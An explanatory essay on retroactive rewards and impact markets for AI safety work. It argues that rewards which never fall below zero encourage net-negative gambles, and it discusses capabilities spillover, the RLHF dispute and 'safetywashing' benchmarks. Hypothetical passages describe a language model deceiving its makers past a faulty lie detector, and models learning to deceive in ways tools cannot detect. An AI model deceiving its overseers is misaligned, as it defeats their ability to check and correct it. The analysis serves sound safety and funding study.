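# Retroactive Rewards for Risky Projects That Happened to Turn Out Well

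## Paying for results after they are known

In retroactive funding, a funder of research, charity or other public goods waits to see how a project turned out and then pays for what it achieved. The payment, called a retroactive reward, may be a prize, a grant or a purchase of certificates. With the more familiar prospective grant, the funder judges what a plan is likely to do and pays before the work starts. Since about 2022 a small group of funders and writers has tried to bring retroactive rewards into AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some AI safety projects could do serious harm themselves, and retroactive funders ordinarily don't charge projects for bad results.

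### One project, three ways to pay

Suppose a researcher wants to build a tool that detects when a language model is lying. The work will take a year and cost $100,000, including her salary, and everyone agrees that it has a one-in-four chance of success.

With a prospective grant, a foundation reads the researcher's proposal in January and pays her the $100,000. If the tool does not work by December, the foundation has lost its money, and the researcher has drawn her salary and owes nothing.

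With a prize, the foundation announces in January that it will give $500,000 for a working lie detector, but it pays nobody until December. The researcher has to cover the project's $100,000 cost herself. If the tool works, she comes out $400,000 ahead, and if it fails, she loses the full $100,000.

The third way is to sell an impact certificate, which is a tradable claim to the credit for a project. In January the researcher sells the certificate for $100,000 to an investor, someone who pays a project's costs early in return for a share of any later reward. In December the foundation, acting as the retro funder (a person or body that pays retroactive rewards), checks whether the tool works. If it does, the foundation buys the certificate for $500,000 and the investor makes $400,000. If it doesn't, nobody buys the certificate and the investor loses $100,000. The researcher receives her salary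 either way, and the foundation pays nothing if the tool fails.

An investor who pays C for a chance p of a reward R profits on average when p × R is greater than C. A 25% chance of a $500,000 reward is worth $125,000 on average. If the investment costs $100,000, the average gain is $25,000, although three in four such investments lose the full $100,000.

Real schemes need more rules than this. In *Impact Markets*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, favoured splitting each certificate into small shares, with pledges that bind investors only once they together cover the project's budget. Otherwise an investor could put $400,000 into a $500,000 medicine factory and be left with worthless shares because the rest of the money never came. He was torn over whether founders should keep some of the shares and perhaps get rich, which would draw more people into starting charities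 but make every success more expensive for the donors.

The idea has two well-known sources. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that people who do good work should issue certificates for it, which donors could buy and resell. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a fund that would pay for public goods once they had proved useful, so that early backers could invest in the hope of that payment. Dawn Drescher's *The Retroactive Funding Landscape* (2023) likens certificates to patents. A certificate gives profit-seeking investors something to own even when anyone may use the underlying idea for free.

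### Value before and after the outcome

Suppose someone offers a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $30 on tails. Before the toss, the bet is worth ½ × $10 − ½ × $30 = −$10, which is its ex ante value. If the coin lands heads, the bettor wins $10, which is its ex post value. The bet was still a bad one, because anyone who took it a hundred times would expect to lose about $1,000.

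A project's ex ante value is its expected value, including harms, given what people could have known before it began. Its ex post value is the value it appears to have had once the outcome is known. Ex post value is always an estimate, because some effects take years to show. A project is net-negative if its ex ante value is below zero, even if it later turns out well.

If tails instead cost nothing, the bet would still be worth +$5 in advance, and its worst result would be zero. Much charity is roughly like this, setting aside the money spent. If the lie detector simply does not work, a year and $100,000 are gone, but the world is otherwise unchanged. The project could also do harm if the tool seems to work and an AI company trusts it to clear a model that is in fact deceiving its makers, then releases the model. The world is then worse off than if the researcher had never done the project.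 The project's value is below zero, possibly far below, but its certificate is worth nothing, just as it would be if the tool had simply not worked.

### Why funders want to wait

The main attraction is that hindsight is easier than forecasting. A foundation that makes grants has to predict which projects will succeed, often in fields where it has no expertise. In Alexander's account, a retro funder only has to work out which ones succeeded: "penicillin obviously worked, and flying cars obviously didn't." Investors do the predicting instead, risking their own money.

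In Alexander's example, many malaria charities each want $1 million. A quarter of them will succeed and produce $5 million in benefits, and the rest will produce nothing. A foundation that cannot tell them apart has to fund four, for $4 million, to get one success. An investor who picks winners half the time spends $2 million per success. At any certificate price between $2 million and $4 million, both the investor and the foundation do better than without the trade. The gain comes entirely from the investor's better judgement. If everyone can see from the start that a project is good, the foundation could have bought the result for the price of a grant, and the certificate only transfers some of the foundation's money to whoever bought first. The unsuccessful charities in this example do no damage.

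Drescher, a co-founder of the platform AI Safety Impact Markets, emphasises overhead. Large funders cannot afford to examine hundreds of independent researchers and tiny think tanks, so they ignore nearly all of them and give large grants to established organisations. Investors who know a few of these researchers and think tanks well could pick out the good ones. Other retro funders mainly want to avoid risk. Governments and large foundations already use social impact bonds, in which private investors pay for a programme and get their money back if it meets set targets. These funders will pay a premium to have somebody else take on the risk of failure.

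OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, adds two reasons specific to AI for paying after results are known. Donors whose wealth is growing quickly could more than double what they have to give by investing now and paying later. And by the time the prizes are due, AI systems may be able to help judge the entries, which would save scarce expert time.

How much easier it is to judge work afterward than to predict its value depends on the work, and penicillin is a favorable example. OscarD thinks a prize would suit hardware for verifying how companies use their computing power, since a funder can specify in detail what the device must do. He doubts that anyone can write such a specification for a solution to the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), and he considers policy work a poor fit because judging a policy idea is harder than coming up with one.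 Much of AI safety is closer to policy than to hardware in this respect. Prizes also give rival teams a reason to keep early results to themselves, and they exclude people who cannot pay for a year's work in advance. Investors could solve this last problem if there were enough of them.

### Manifund's trials and the money of 2026

Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, has tried hardest to make such a market work. It published its account of the attempt, *What happened to impact markets?*, in the second half of 2026. Its parent charity began in 2022 with a $500,000 grant from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and a plan to let users of the prediction market Manifold give their winnings to charity. Manifund itself came out of conversations with Alexander, who had run one round of grants and, according to Manifund, disliked picking the winners himself.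 They decided to run a round of small grants for forecasting projects as an impact market, and built the first site in under two weeks.

After investors bought in, there was nothing to evaluate for six months while the grantees worked. During that time, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the Future Fund, suggested regranting, which means giving individuals a budget to award at their own discretion. A donor came forward in mid-2023, and regranting and ordinary public grant applications became most of what Manifund does.

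The plan had been to prove the idea through small demonstrations, but Manifund says this "didn't pan out". At small scale, the benefits did not justify the added complexity. Few people have the judgement of a good early-stage investor, and coordinating everyone is expensive. Manifund also came to think that charitable founders could get many of the benefits by setting up an ordinary company. Early funders would buy shares in it, and large funders would later pay it prizes. Company law already settles most questions about who owns what. Interest had also faded. When Manifund's founder offered a session on impact markets at a 2026 conference where Christiano was speaking, nobody signed up. Manifund does not discuss harmful projects in its account, so the trials are weak evidence either way about harm.

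Manifund still calls impact markets the best system it knows for coordinating philanthropy at scale, and thinks the large amount of AI money entering philanthropy makes this the time to return to them. Its cautious first steps are demonstrations with pretend dollars and published estimates of which funders have chosen well.

In *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Manifund estimates what early donors to Timaeus, an AI safety research group, would have earned had it been a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 through Manifund. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. If Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit for that grant, its share is $32 million, about 53 times what it raised in 2023, and Manifund's stake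 would have grown to $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total. Manifund makes clear that the 20% is a guess. A larger problem is that the $160 million is itself a prospective grant, for work Resolution has yet to do. The 53-fold return therefore measures how well the early donors anticipated Coefficient Giving's opinion, not how much good Timaeus did.

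A reader of that post suggested a simpler arrangement. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and a large foundation later gives it $500,000, $50,000 of the second grant would go back to the small funder. This would give small funders a reason to go first, whereas now they have a reason to wait whenever they expect a large foundation to fund the project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker in the field, already has something similar for its early "speculation" grants.

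The new money is real, though its size is uncertain. In September, Stan (2026) wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a further $40 billion a year depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had gone public by 26 November. That day, Austin Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the field's main donors are heavily exposed to such a fall. A crash would reduce the number of prospective grants, but it would be worse for retroactive rewards, because people who had already spent their money relying on a promise would go unpaid. The FTX Future Fund, Manifund's first backer, disappeared within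 months of that first grant when FTX went bankrupt.

Funders paid out little retroactively in 2026. The clearest case is the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction from the people in charge of them. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 for the year, about half in prospective grants and half in prizes for finished work, with no application needed for the prizes. Harms (2026) reports in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* that by the end of September the fund's manager had awarded $27,000 and then $48,000 to about two dozen researchers, and hoped to give out more than $60,000 in December. Harms calls the awards more ad hoc than he would like. He wants them to become "regular, predictable, and large", which makes sense because a reward can influence what people work on only if they expect it. The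 fund would also welcome deals in which an investor backs a researcher in exchange for a share of later prizes, which would make its prizes much like a certificate market.

Other prizes are closer to ordinary contests. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize* offers $20,000 for the best research on how AI systems treat one another, with a deadline of 1 May 2027. *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report from October, describes a much larger prize. The nonprofit SFC is offering $5 million to $20 million to non-governmental bodies that get the leading AI companies to help inspect one another's security before they deploy new models. The investor Jaan Tallinn is providing at least $5 million of it.

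Purchase commitments, in which a funder promises in advance to buy a product that meets a specification, seem to have only been proposed in AI safety so far. OscarD suggests one for devices that would let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones.

Prospective grants still total far more than the retroactive funding described above. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has £27 million for its Alignment Project and chose the first 60 recipients in advance. *Announcing Trace* describes Manifund's grants database, which covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, some of it roughly estimated.

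If even a small part of the new money went into retroactive rewards, researchers and investors would begin to plan around them. The researcher with the lie detector might then have to choose between two projects. At worst, the first would achieve nothing. The second could succeed more spectacularly, but it could also do great damage that neither she nor her investor would have to pay for. How would the prospect of a reward affect her choice and the investor's?

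## Why rewards that never fall below zero favour harmful gambles

The researcher and the investor would both have a financial reason to choose a dangerous project over a safe one. Suppose each project costs $100,000 and has an even chance of success. The safe one does $400,000 of good if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so before costs it is worth $200,000 on average. The dangerous one does $1 million of good if it succeeds and $2 million of damage if it fails, so it is worth minus $500,000 on average. A retro funder who pays the full value of any good done will pay an average of $200,000 for the safe project and $500,000 for the dangerous one, because nobody has to pay for the damage. After costs, the investor expects to make $100,000 from the safe project and $400,000 from the dangerous one.

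The general argument has four premises:

1. A retroactive reward grows with the good that a project turns out to have done.
2. A project that does harm earns nothing, the same as a project that has no effect.
3. Some people choose or finance projects partly for the money.
4. Some projects can do a great deal of harm.

If all four hold, some projects that do more harm than good on average will still be attractive investments, and some people will start them.

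### How the argument developed

A reader raised an early version of this objection in the discussion under Paul Christiano's *Certificates of impact* (2014), which proposed tradable credit. The reader argued that the system would encourage risky kinds of altruism, such as "enacting big political changes or developing risky tech". This may have been Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher who later writers say was probably the first to notice the problem.

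The Effective Altruism Forum user Ofer explained the mechanism in a short post, probably in October 2020. A project may begin with a serious risk of disaster and avoid it by luck. If later evaluators ignore that risk, the project's certificates will be valuable, and anyone considering a similar project can hope for the same reward. If the disaster does happen, the price of the certificates cannot fall below zero.

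Drescher, who was planning a certificate marketplace, called this the "distribution mismatch". The investor's profit and the project's value to the world have different probability distributions, because the investor can lose only the stake while the world can lose far more. Drescher compares the market to a first-aid quiz in which right answers earn points and wrong answers lose none. Anyone who ticks every box gets full marks, but giving all of those treatments to a patient with a nosebleed would probably kill them.

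In June 2022 Ofer and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the full argument in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*. They wrote that a risky project's certificates can sell for a high price "even if everyone believes" that the project is net-negative, because buyers are paying for the chance that it turns out well. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which one over-optimistic funder out of many backs a bad project by mistake. Ofer commented under the post that, with retroactive rewards, no one needs to think the project is a good idea.

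### What the investor counts and what the world gets

Let p be the chance that a project succeeds, B the value of the benefit if it does, H the size of the harm if it doesn't, and c the cost. Assume that the retro funder pays the full B for a success. The investor's test from the first section then becomes

p × B > c.

The project is worth doing only if

p × B − (1 − p) × H > c.

The two conditions differ by (1 − p) × H, the average harm. The project is profitable but net-negative whenever p × B is between c and c plus the average harm.

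In *Impact Markets*, Alexander describes a $1 million project to cure malaria in Senegal. It has a 75% chance of producing $5 million in benefits and a 25% chance of giving everyone cancer, a loss of $100 million. An investor whom Alexander calls "smart-but-amoral" expects to get back 0.75 × $5 million = $3.75 million on the $1 million investment. The project's expected value to the world is 0.75 × $5 million − 0.25 × $100 million = −$21.25 million, or −$22.25 million after subtracting its cost.

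Alexander's own total is minus $20 million. He subtracts the $25 million average harm from the full $5 million, as though the cure were certain, but counts the $5 million in only 75% of cases when calculating the investor's return. Counting it in 75% of cases in both calculations gives a total of minus $21.25 million.

The cancer could be much less severe and the project would still be a bad one. Setting the second condition to equality gives H = (p × B − c) ÷ (1 − p), which here is $2.75 million ÷ 0.25 = $11 million. Any harm above $11 million makes the project net-negative, and no amount of harm makes it unprofitable:

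| Harm if the project fails | Investor's average profit | Average value to the world, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.75 million | $2.75 million |
| $5 million | $2.75 million | $1.5 million |
| $11 million | $2.75 million | $0 |
| $20 million | $2.75 million | −$2.25 million |
| $100 million | $2.75 million | −$22.25 million |

An investor values a malaria project with no side effects exactly as much as one that might give a whole country cancer. The price of a certificate can reveal how likely the project is to succeed and how much good it would then do, but it contains no information about H. For the same reason, a retro funder can't solve the problem by paying less. Cutting the payment for a success from $5 million to $1.3 million would make Alexander's project unprofitable, since 75% of $1.3 million is less than the $1 million cost, but it would also make the harmless version unprofitable,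 even though that version is worth doing.

The problem arises because the foundation pays based on how the gamble turned out, rather than whether it was worth taking. It arises even if the researcher, the investor and the foundation all know these numbers from the start and agree that the project has a 75% chance of success and an average value far below zero. Better forecasts would not help, since the investor's forecast is already perfect. The foundation isn't deceived either, because if it buys the certificate, it gets a real $5 million benefit for $5 million.

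A project can be net-negative even if it usually fails harmlessly. The lie detector from the first section has a 25% chance of working and earns the investor $25,000 on average. Suppose it also has a 70% chance of doing nothing and a 5% chance that an AI company trusts it and releases a deceptive model. The project is net-negative if the resulting damage is more than $500,000, because 5% of that is $25,000. A model that had deceived its makers could easily do more damage than that. Most people would see the project as cheap research that will probably come to nothing.

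### Bigger gambles and missing precautions

The same incentive affects how people carry out a project after they choose it. A coin toss between doing $1 million of good and $1 million of harm has an average value of zero, but it earns an average reward of $500,000. If the stakes rise to $10 million each way, the average value is still zero, but the average reward rises to $5 million. An investor who cares only about profit would want to make Alexander's project ten times larger, because at the same odds and ten times the cost, the investor's expected profit would rise to $27.5 million, while the world's expected loss would rise to $222.5 million.

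Precautions become a pure expense for the investor. Suppose that after the $1 million has gone into developing the malaria drug, a final safety trial would cost $200,000 and reliably reveal the cancer before anyone took the drug. The trial would prevent an average of $25 million in harm, far more than it costs. But the investor earns nothing from a failure, whether it is harmful or harmless, so the trial only lowers the expected profit by $200,000.

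People may also become more reckless partway through a project. Suppose a safety organisation started with a sensible plan but is now clearly failing and will achieve nothing, so its certificates are about to become worthless. Ofer has pointed out that if its leaders own some of those certificates, they now have a reason to try something dangerous with a small chance of a spectacular result. They would lose almost nothing if it went wrong, and the harm would fall on other people.

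### A seller with twenty gambles

A person who invests in one malaria project has a one-in-four chance of losing $1 million, which will put some people off. Spreading money across many projects removes nearly all of that risk. Suppose a seller finances twenty such projects in twenty countries, with the same odds in each and independent results. On average, fifteen succeed and five cause disasters. The seller spends $20 million on all twenty, sells only the fifteen successes to a retro funder for $75 million, and makes a profit of $55 million.

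The seller loses money only if fewer than four of the twenty succeed, and the chance of that is less than one in ten million. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.7%. Five disasters do $500 million of harm, while the fifteen successes produce $75 million of benefits. Diversification almost eliminates the seller's risk but does not reduce the risk to the twenty countries.

Meanwhile, the retro funder has paid a fair price for each of fifteen projects, all of which worked. If it judges its performance by reviewing those purchases, it will find nothing wrong.

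A reader of *Certificates of impact* pointed out that people could easily leave out their failures. Suppose you save a stranger's life and issue a certificate for it, and the stranger turns out to be an axe murderer. You might now have to pay someone to take the certificate, or you could hide it. Someone replying in the same discussion conceded that the system "offers no protection against people doing bad things", and added that even if people did pay others to take bad certificates, the price would be far too low, so the law and other existing institutions would still have to prevent harm.

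The result doesn't depend on secrecy, although secrecy makes the seller's position more comfortable. Twenty separate investors could each finance one project in public view. Fifteen would make $4 million each and five would lose $1 million each, for the same combined profit of $55 million and the same $500 million of harm. With a public register of certificates, the retro funder could learn about the five disasters, but the incentive would change only if the funder then paid less for the successes, or if somebody made the five losing investors pay for the damage.

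### When failure means extinction

In all of these cases the investor at least risks losing the stake. Drescher noticed that even this restraint disappears when a project's bad outcome is human extinction, because everyone's money would then be useless, including the money of people who refused to invest.

Suppose that the malaria project's 25% chance of disaster were a chance of extinction. An investor who thinks only about money can ignore that outcome, because money would be useless if everyone were dead. In every case where money still matters, the project has succeeded and paid $5 million. The investor should therefore be willing to pay up to $5 million for the certificate, even though an ordinary 75% chance of the same reward would be worth only $3.75 million. The reward B and the cost c now both count only with probability p, so the investor buys if p × B > p × c. This simplifies to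 B > c, so the chance of failure no longer affects the decision.

Investors want to stay alive, so one who believed the project couldn't go ahead without their money would have a strong selfish reason to refuse. The argument applies to investors who expect someone else to fund it if they don't. They face the same risk of extinction whether or not they invest, and their decision affects only whether they share in the profits. Drescher expects investors to reason this way, and compares it to the argument that selling shares in a harmful company achieves nothing because someone else will buy them. If enough investors think this, they will fund the project without any of them feeling responsible for it.

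When a project has a 1% chance of causing extinction, ignoring that chance makes the certificate worth only about 1% more. The much larger distortion, which affects every harmful project, is that investors count harm as zero, even the deaths of everyone on Earth.

### Altruism and reputation

The purely selfish investor is a simplification, and Drescher's team objected that the people involved in impact markets were nothing like that. In their reply to Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, the team's three members wrote that they had been active in effective altruism for almost twenty years combined, and that they wanted to be able to pay the rent rather than get rich.

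Partial altruism does make a difference, and the algebra can show how much. Let a be the amount an investor would give up to spare other people one dollar of harm. The retro funder pays exactly what a success is worth, so everyone other than the investor breaks even on successes and loses (1 − p) × H on average from failures. The investor will go ahead if

p × B − c > a × (1 − p) × H.

When a is zero, this is the selfish investor's condition, and when a is one, it is the condition for the project to be worth doing. With Alexander's numbers, the condition is that $2.75 million exceeds a × $25 million, so anyone who would give up more than 11 cents to spare others a dollar of harm will refuse. If the side effects would cost $20 million, though, only people who would give up more than 55 cents will refuse, and many decent people don't value strangers' money that highly. A modest amount of altruism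 is enough to stop the most destructive projects, provided investors recognise the harm and nobody less scrupulous buys the certificate instead.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt think that large sums of money bias the judgement of even the most careful and well-meaning people, who can talk themselves into believing that a profitable project is also a good one. They applied this concern to the people building impact markets. A founder could hope to sell the credit for a market that did a lot of good, but would owe nothing if it did a lot of harm. They therefore wanted donors to fund this work only with prospective grants. Drescher's team said it was willing to keep its own market-related work out of other people's prize contests if that was the consensus.

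Concern for reputation can deter even people who don't care about the harm. For the malaria investor to stay away, a disaster would have to cost them about $11 million in lost business and standing, on top of the $1 million stake. That is much less than the $100 million of harm, and a professional investor with a long career ahead might well have that much to lose, but someone who is anonymous or plans to do this only once would not. If the project were ten times larger, the lost business and standing would have to cost $110 million, but the investor would have no more reputation to lose than before.

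*Crypto loves impact markets* (2022), an account of a conference on funding public goods, treats the risk as less serious, arguing that society already has legal and social tools against people with bad aims and that impact markets are not powerful enough to get around them. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about a funder who sets out to do harm, but the investor in Alexander's example has no such aim and would be delighted if the malaria drug worked. Law and public opinion also deal much better with a visible injury to people who can complain than with, say, a research result that slightly speeds up a dangerous technology.

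### Payment within weeks

Some retro funders pay soon after work is finished. For example, Drescher's team ran a contest for forum articles, and the Corrigibility Research Fund now gives prizes for existing research. A few weeks after an article appears, most of its effects are still to come, so the funder has to estimate them, much as it would for a prospective grant. A careful funder would subtract the likely harms. A dangerous project has also had little time to get lucky, so the funder is less likely to reward it for luck.

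This works only if the benefits and harms are about equally hard to see at the time of payment. Alexander's example, with its total of minus $20 million, happens to show what can go wrong. Suppose the malaria drug works every time, but in a quarter of cases it causes cancer ten years later. A foundation that looks at the country after six months sees that malaria has gone and pays $5 million. The investor now makes a certain profit of $4 million, instead of an average of $2.75 million with a risk of loss.

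A foundation that waited ten years would pay nothing in the cases where cancer appeared. The investor's average return would fall from $5 million to $3.75 million, which is still far more than the $1 million cost, so investors would still have a reason to fund the harmful project. Waiting can also allow the damage to spread. One commenter on the 2022 post worried most about activities with lasting effects whose value takes years to establish, because people might do a lot of them before anyone finds out whether they were good.

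### Prizes that nobody can trade

None of the four premises mentions certificates. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt think that resale makes the problem worse but that it exists without resale too.

An ordinary prize does discourage risky projects in some ways that a certificate market doesn't. A researcher who builds a lie detector for a prize has to pay her own costs and usually won't recover them. She can't spread her money over twenty projects or sell her stake halfway through, and her name is on the work. Most people in her position would think hard before starting, even if the average return were good.

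These brakes are weaker for a wealthy laboratory, which can pay for many attempts from its own budget and enter only the best results. They hardly work for projects that take little money or time. If an article takes two weekends to write, c is close to zero and almost any chance of a prize makes it worth writing. An article that takes so little work can still do a lot of harm if it explains to the wrong readers how to do something dangerous.

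Drescher's team was reassured by the history of prizes, noting that contests have long rewarded results regardless of whether the attempt was wise, and "don't routinely seem to cause catastrophes". This record is good evidence that the incentive rarely leads to disaster in fields where people have offered prizes. But a failed entry in those fields usually harms only the person who paid for it, so the record is weaker evidence about fields where failures can be catastrophic. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were most worried about work on risks that humans create, and about efforts to recruit people or raise money for such work. Their examples include dangerous experiments in machine learning or virology, publicity for hazardous information, and projects that intensify competition among AI laboratories.

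### How much harm to expect overall

Retroactive rewards also finance good projects that no foundation would have found, so a reward scheme may be worthwhile even though it finances some profitable but harmful ones. In the comments on the 2022 post, Ofer suggested a way to weigh the good projects against the harmful ones. Suppose donors promise to spend $10 million on certificates five years from now. The promise leads investors to finance some projects now, but it also uses up $10 million that would otherwise have gone, as prospective grants, to projects that a funder had judged good on the whole. The scheme is an improvement only if the investors' projects have the higher average value, harms included. Ofer tentatively guessed that the average value of the investors' projects would be below zero.

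Another commenter accepted that the harms could be large but asked whether they outweighed the benefits, and suspected that a well-funded market would choose projects better than a few experts. Ofer agreed that an efficient market would find some excellent projects that ordinary funders miss, but said it would also finance terrible ones and would have no reliable way to tell the two apart.

The disagreement is about how often projects in the field risk serious harm. Ofer believes that most projects with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) also have a substantial chance of causing one. If so, whether a project is worth doing often depends on its possible harm, which investors have no financial reason to investigate. If most projects instead fail harmlessly, as the unsuccessful malaria charities in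 the first section did, ignoring harm makes little difference, and investors' superior judgement is almost entirely a benefit.

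## How safety research and publication can do hidden harm

If the malaria drug in Alexander's example gave people cancer, everyone would eventually know, but research can do damage that is much harder to see. A foundation might pay in full for a result that left the world worse off, even though nobody had concealed anything from it. Such a result has a hidden downside, a possible harm that whoever pays the reward does not see or count.

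### Three ways to overpay for a lie detector

Suppose the lie detector works, and in December the foundation pays $500,000 for it.

The project may have been a near miss. To test her tool, the researcher needed a model that lies well, so she trained one and kept it on a badly protected server. There was a 10% chance that criminals would steal the model and use it to commit $20 million of fraud, so the expected harm was $2 million, four times the reward. Nobody stole the model, so the foundation sees a working tool and no damage.

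The tool may instead have a harmful side effect. The researcher's way of reading a model's internal states also shows engineers how to train stronger models more cheaply, and AI companies adopt it. If stronger models then arrive before anyone knows how to control them, the tool also does harm every time it works.

Or the harm may be delayed. The researcher publishes the tool, and developers start using it during training to reward models that appear honest. Two years later, some models have learned to deceive people in ways the tool can't detect. None of this has happened by December.

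Strictly speaking, only the near miss is a lucky gamble, meaning a bad bet that happened to turn out well. In the side-effect case, the harm has already happened and the foundation hasn't noticed, so the tool's ex post value is lower than the foundation thinks and may be negative. In the delayed-harm case, it is still unsettled whether the project will turn out well.

To recognise a near miss, the foundation would need to know who could reach the server and what odds of harm a security expert would have given in January. Plans and incident logs from the time would help. To recognise a side effect, it has to estimate how much longer AI companies would have taken to reach their current models if nobody had built the tool. To recognise a delayed harm, it has to forecast what people will do with the tool or wait until the harm appears.

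### The dispute over human feedback

Most of the argument about side effects in AI safety concerns capabilities spillover, which happens when work meant to make AI safer speeds up AI capabilities. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second one scores highly.

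Christiano worked on this method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wanted a basic way of training AI on human judgement, so that researchers could move on to harder cases where people can't easily tell whether an answer is good. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained partly with human feedback, and investment in AI surged.

Christiano defended his work on human feedback in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought that training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would soon have developed human feedback anyway. He added that safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. If, for illustration, a tenth of AI researchers work on safety, and each advances capabilities a tenth as much as a colleague working on capabilities, safety research adds about 1% to the pace of progress,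 or about five weeks over ten years. Christiano's own "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

Christiano also argued that holding back could backfire. If researchers avoid making models useful, people will underestimate what the models can do, and progress will come later in a more sudden jump. He preferred gradual progress because he expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems that were close to dangerous.

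Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't realised how good language models already were. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

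The gap narrowed when they compared numbers. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it, and Christiano was happy to accept that. Christiano then estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the $10 billion to go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does. He also worried about the number of companies joining the race.

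They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's effect to attribute to human feedback. Habryka attributed at least half to it, which is at least four to eight weeks by his figures. Christiano thought a version trained on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect, so his figure would be close to zero.

*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a small model trained with human feedback to those from a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI's headline comparison was with ordinary GPT-3, although the essay assumes the larger model had already learned from example answers. The comparison therefore shows that training on some kind of human data makes a model much more useful, but not that example conversations would have been too weak. The essay also mentions Microsoft's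 Bing chatbot, which gave some unhinged answers in early 2023 and apparently hadn't been through human-feedback training. The Bing example fits Habryka's view, although the account of how Microsoft trained the chatbot relies on an outsider's guesses.

The estimates in weeks are judgements that no experiment could check. Two people who knew the history well, and who already knew how successful ChatGPT had become, still gave estimates of the effect of its release that differed by at least a factor of four. A retro funder deciding whether to reward the invention of human feedback would know that the method worked, but would have to make the same kind of estimate about how much later it would otherwise have arrived.

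### Whether to publish interpretability results

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models, and some fear that their findings will also help people build better ones. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes one example, Hungry Hungry Hippos, a language model design whose creators drew on interpretability research. The case study says the design is unlikely to become the state of the art or bring powerful AI much closer. It still treats the example as a strong reason not to publish most good interpretability research, and suggests less risky ways to share such research.

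The example proves that spillover from interpretability can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it does or how much it matters. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* concludes that there is no general answer, because results differ in how much they help alignment and how much they help capabilities. One commenter doubted that interpretability called for special caution, and thought researchers in any field should consider holding back a result if they strongly suspect it will advance capabilities.

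Retroactive rewards give researchers a financial reason to publish results they might otherwise withhold. In the discussion under *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Drescher named papers, articles and books as the best things to certify, partly because each leaves something a buyer can verify. A researcher may do more good by showing a sensitive result only to a few trusted colleagues than by publishing it, but a foundation that rewards only published work will then pay her nothing.

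### Do safety tests measure safety?

A foundation might try to avoid these arguments by paying for better scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. It would then need to know whether a better score means a safer model or just a more capable one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 26 chat models.

They first gave each model a single capability score by combining its results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, using the weights that made the models' scores differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score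 as less safe.

| Benchmark | What a good score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
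| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. If a foundation offered a prize for the best score on TruthfulQA, a company could win it by training a larger model. The foundation would then be paying directly for capabilities and recording the result as safety.

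Small differences in a scoring method can greatly change what it rewards. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across language models, because it also rewards answering more questions correctly. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy correlated at 20.1%. A foundation that compared models by Brier score would mostly be rewarding knowledge rather than calibration.

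This is good evidence that people can pass off capability gains as safety gains, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing", but it doesn't show how much safety research speeds up capabilities. Someone could find a way to make existing models more truthful without making them better at anything else, and the 81.2% correlation would not count against that method. The study also leaves out interpretability, where people have worried a lot about spillover, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

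### Measurements since 2024

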